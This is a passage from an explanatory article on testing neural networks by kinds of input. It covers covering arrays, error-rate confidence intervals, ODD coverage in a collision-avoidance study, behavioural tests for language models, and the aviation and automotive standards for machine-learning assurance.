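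| Night | Full view | Full view | Partly hidden |

A set of tests like this is called a covering array. *Explainable AI*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, suggests using covering arrays to include rare combinations when testing autonomous systems. The tests here cover 100% of pairs, but none includes a partly hidden pedestrian at night in the rain. An assessor with a list of the nine missing cells would know exactly which photographs to ask for, unlike an assessor with a list of inactive neurons.

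One photograph per cell isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Suppose the team collects 900 photographs, 50 for each cell, and the network misses five of the 50 partly hidden pedestrians at night in the rain. The measured miss rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If the network had missed none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%:

upper limit after n tests without a miss = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

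To bring this limit below 1%, the team would need 299 photographs without a miss in each cell, or 5,382 in total.

Checking many cells also makes false alarms likely. Even if the true miss rate were 4% in every cell, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one of the 18 cells having five or more misses. The team should collect new photographs for the worst cell before concluding that the network has a weakness there.

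### Two million data points and 2.6% coverage

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied this kind of counting to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They described an encounter by five variables and divided each into sections:

| Variable | Sections at first | Sections used |
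|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate | 32 | 1 |
| Seconds until closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |

The first column of numbers gives 55,296,000 cells and the second gives 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then removed cells in which a collision was physically out of reach. The aircraft can close a vertical gap by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and a near-collision means a gap of under 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that still matters is:

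h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet, so a gap of 1,000 feet is safe. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells. The 1.97 million rows of existing data reached 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising, because nobody had designed the original scenarios for coverage. More usefully, the method lists the missing cells, and engineers can turn each one into a new scenario.

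Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety depends on what they chose to merge and leave out. The largest cut came from merging sections, so a cell now counts as covered even if the tests tried only one of the nine kinds of previous advice, even though that advice helps determine the next. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is safe only if the system never tells a pilot to turn a safe climb into a descent, which a tester would want to check.

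They also point out that a covered cell can still contain a fault that the tests missed. A test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault disturbs the computation, and the disturbance shows in the output. Covering a cell satisfies only the first of these conditions.

### Output ranges and learned attributes

Altitude and speed are easy to divide into sections. Photographs are harder, because somebody has to label each one with attributes such as weather.

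One way round this is to divide up the output instead. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021), in *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, studied how realistic changes to road images affect both a driving network's output and its neuron coverage. In an invented example of output coverage, steering angles from −30° (left) to 30° (right) are divided into six sections of 10°. Tests that produce angles of −25°, −4°, 3° and 12° cover four of the six. One of the missing sections contains the sharpest right turns, a gap any driver would understand.

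However, a network that swerved right on a straight road would fill that section. Counting the correct angles is better than counting the network's own. Even then, a section mixes different situations, since a car may steer right because of a bend, a parked lorry or a child.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network find the attributes. Its encoder compresses each image into d numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into an image. They divide the range of each number into k sections with equal shares of the training data:

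coverage = combinations of sections that the tests reach / kᵈ

When two numbers described each image and each number's range had ten sections, a set of 45 handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 possible combinations. The researchers had deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6, and when they decoded missing combinations into images, they saw that some were missing for that reason. The attributes have no names, but a tester can at least look at images of the missing combinations.

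Byun and colleagues used the measure to choose tests for nine networks. They compared it with choosing inputs at random and with choosing those for which the network's output was least certain. The table gives the share of tests that exposed failures at the finer of their two coverage settings.

| Task | Random | Learned attributes | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% |
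| Steering a car | 16–17% | 40–65% | 56–78% |

The method did worse than random selection on digits and about the same on small photographs. It did well on steering, where the test images came from different conditions than the training images, probably because it favours unfamiliar inputs. It also produced a better balance of steering angles than random selection. But selecting inputs by uncertainty alone found more failures on every task and required no units, although uncertainty can't be used to measure how complete a set of tests is.

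An advantage over neuron coverage is that the score doesn't depend on the network under test, so retraining that network doesn't change it. It does depend on the encoder, and a different encoder might divide the same images differently.

### Error rates for subgroups

An average score can hide a group for which a network works badly. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* illustrates this with a pedestrian detector that scores 80% overall but does consistently worse on dark-skinned pedestrians. The remedy is to score the network separately for each value of an attribute that an expert considers relevant to safety.

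Labelling real photographs with all these attributes is expensive, so the researchers used a driving simulator, where each pedestrian's position is already known. They moved one pedestrian around a scene without changing anything else. The network did better on nearby pedestrians, as expected, but distance couldn't explain all the variation in performance between positions.

A weak subgroup doesn't reveal the cause of the weakness. Suppose a network misses 20% of people in dark coats and 5% of people in light coats, whatever the time of day. If 80% of the pedestrians photographed at night wear dark coats, but only 20% of those photographed by day do, the miss rates are:

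night: 0.8 · 20% + 0.2 · 5% = 17%

day: 0.2 · 20% + 0.8 · 5% = 8%

Night looks twice as dangerous, although darkness has no effect. Adding night photographs of people in pale coats would therefore help less than an engineer might expect. A simulator can separate the two explanations by changing only the lighting or only the coat, as an MC/DC test would. Engineers would still have to check the result on real pedestrians, because the test covers only simulated ones.

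### Behavioural tests for language models

CheckList, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought a similar approach to language software. The tester lists abilities that the software needs, such as understanding negation, and writes tests of three types for them. For a program that rates reviews as positive or negative, they could look like this:

| Type | Test | Expected result |
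|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food was not good" | Negative |
| Invariance | Change "Chicago" to "Dallas" in a review | The rating stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Add "I will never come back" | The rating does not become more positive |

The last two don't require anyone to know the correct rating, so a tester can apply them to thousands of unlabelled reviews.

A chatbot's answers are harder to check, because many wordings can be right. Later methods, such as LMUnit, therefore state each test as a question in plain language and have a language model score the chatbot's answer against it. A bank could check every reply about a loan with the question "Does it state the interest rate?" Someone who knows about loans but not programming can write that test, and a customer can understand the result.

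The scoring model can make mistakes too, so people need to check a sample of its scores. Developers call these "unit tests", but each one runs the entire model, and the unit it tests is a requirement on the answer rather than a part of the network. A model that passes tests on 100 short sentences containing "not" may still misread a double negative in a contract.

### What standards ask for

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and organises evidence around safety requirements for the AI system, its data and its life cycle.

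Aviation guidance relies more explicitly on kinds of input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage is of little use for neural networks, because a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its alternative in a concept paper in 2024. A company that seeks approval for a machine-learning system should, among other things:

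- have experts review the attributes in the ODD, their ranges and how they depend on one another;
- check that the test data cover the whole ODD;
- evaluate performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD attributes;
- test every requirement, and also try inputs from outside the ODD.

To check that the data is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each, as in the VerticalCAS study. It doesn't prescribe how small the boxes should be, and it expects each case to need expert judgement. It concedes that for images it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving limited guidance on how to define the ODD.

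The concept paper is guidance, not law, and EASA is still revising it. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The third issue extends the guidance to more automated systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA's announcement (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

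An international committee is also writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It centers on the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines this as "a single entity for assurance purposes". The committee has in effect chosen a whole network, or sometimes several, as the smallest unit to assess.

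The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after release. It also excludes the two most critical levels of aircraft software. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. It was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different concern, that the draft focuses on how developers build a model instead of on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to state requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. It has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A mistake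 by this network carries little risk because the pilot makes the decision.

### Missing kinds and uneven cells

A list of situations can omit one that matters. If nobody thinks of wheelchairs, the team can cover every cell without testing the network on a wheelchair. The simulator in the HUDD study, for example, had no setting for visible teeth, which seem to have caused some of the failures.

Lists of requirements for ordinary software can be incomplete too. Engineers can add a kind of input whenever they find a failure that no existing kind explains, and a monitor can flag inputs that look unlike the training data. Heatmap groups and learned features can suggest further kinds, but engineers still cannot prove that the list is complete.

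Behaviour can also change sharply inside a cell. If a tester of the speed limiter divides speeds into sections of 30 km/h, a test at 100 km/h covers the section from 90 to 120 but doesn't reveal the mistyped limit of 95. An experienced tester would try 91 km/h, because the requirement specifies where the behaviour should change. For a pedestrian detector, nobody knows where the changes are. Adversarial examples show that barely visible changes to a few pixels can make a network fail on a photograph it had got right.

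Smaller cells help with speeds but not with adversarial examples, since no practical attribute separates two photographs that look identical. A team can test the system on random photographs from a cell and report the error rate. That rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in ordinary use if the photographs resemble those the system will meet. It gives no protection against someone who searches for photographs the system gets wrong.

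### How far a kind of input behaves like a unit

Kinds of input are easier to describe than any of the candidates inside the network. The claim "misses at most 5% of pedestrians at night in the rain" uses words that every user knows, and enough photographs could disprove it. The boundaries of each kind need care, but a team can define "night", for example, by a measured light level.

They also let users act without knowing the cause of a failure. If a car does badly in snow, the manufacturer can exclude snow from the ODD, and a driver can see the snow and take over. This works only for conditions that somebody can recognise in time. A manufacturer can't exclude partly hidden pedestrians, because drivers would then have to spot them all themselves, which is the detector's job.

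A team can test a network on one kind of input at a time but cannot repair it for that kind alone. A tester can run it on only night photographs, for example, but retraining it to do better at night changes weights that it also uses by day. After any such change, the team has to test the network on every kind of input again.

For composability, the overall error rate follows from the rates in the cells:

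overall rate = Σ (share of use in the cell · error rate in the cell)

A customer can estimate their overall error rate by weighting the rate for each kind of input by how often they encounter it. If a network misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, a customer who meets 20% of pedestrians at night should expect to miss 3.6% overall, and one who meets 60% at night should expect 6.8%. Neither could have calculated this from neuron coverage. The estimate is less reliable if the customer's nights differ from those in the test data, for example because the streets have no lamps. No one can calculate the rate for an untested combination of conditions from the rates for similar ones, since rain and darkness together may be far worse than either alone.

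Kinds of input stay the same when a network is retrained. "Pedestrians at night" still has the same meaning, and a tester can reuse the same photographs. The error rate for each kind can change, however, and a new version with a better average may be worse at night. An assessor can therefore keep the old list of kinds of input but needs new results for each one.
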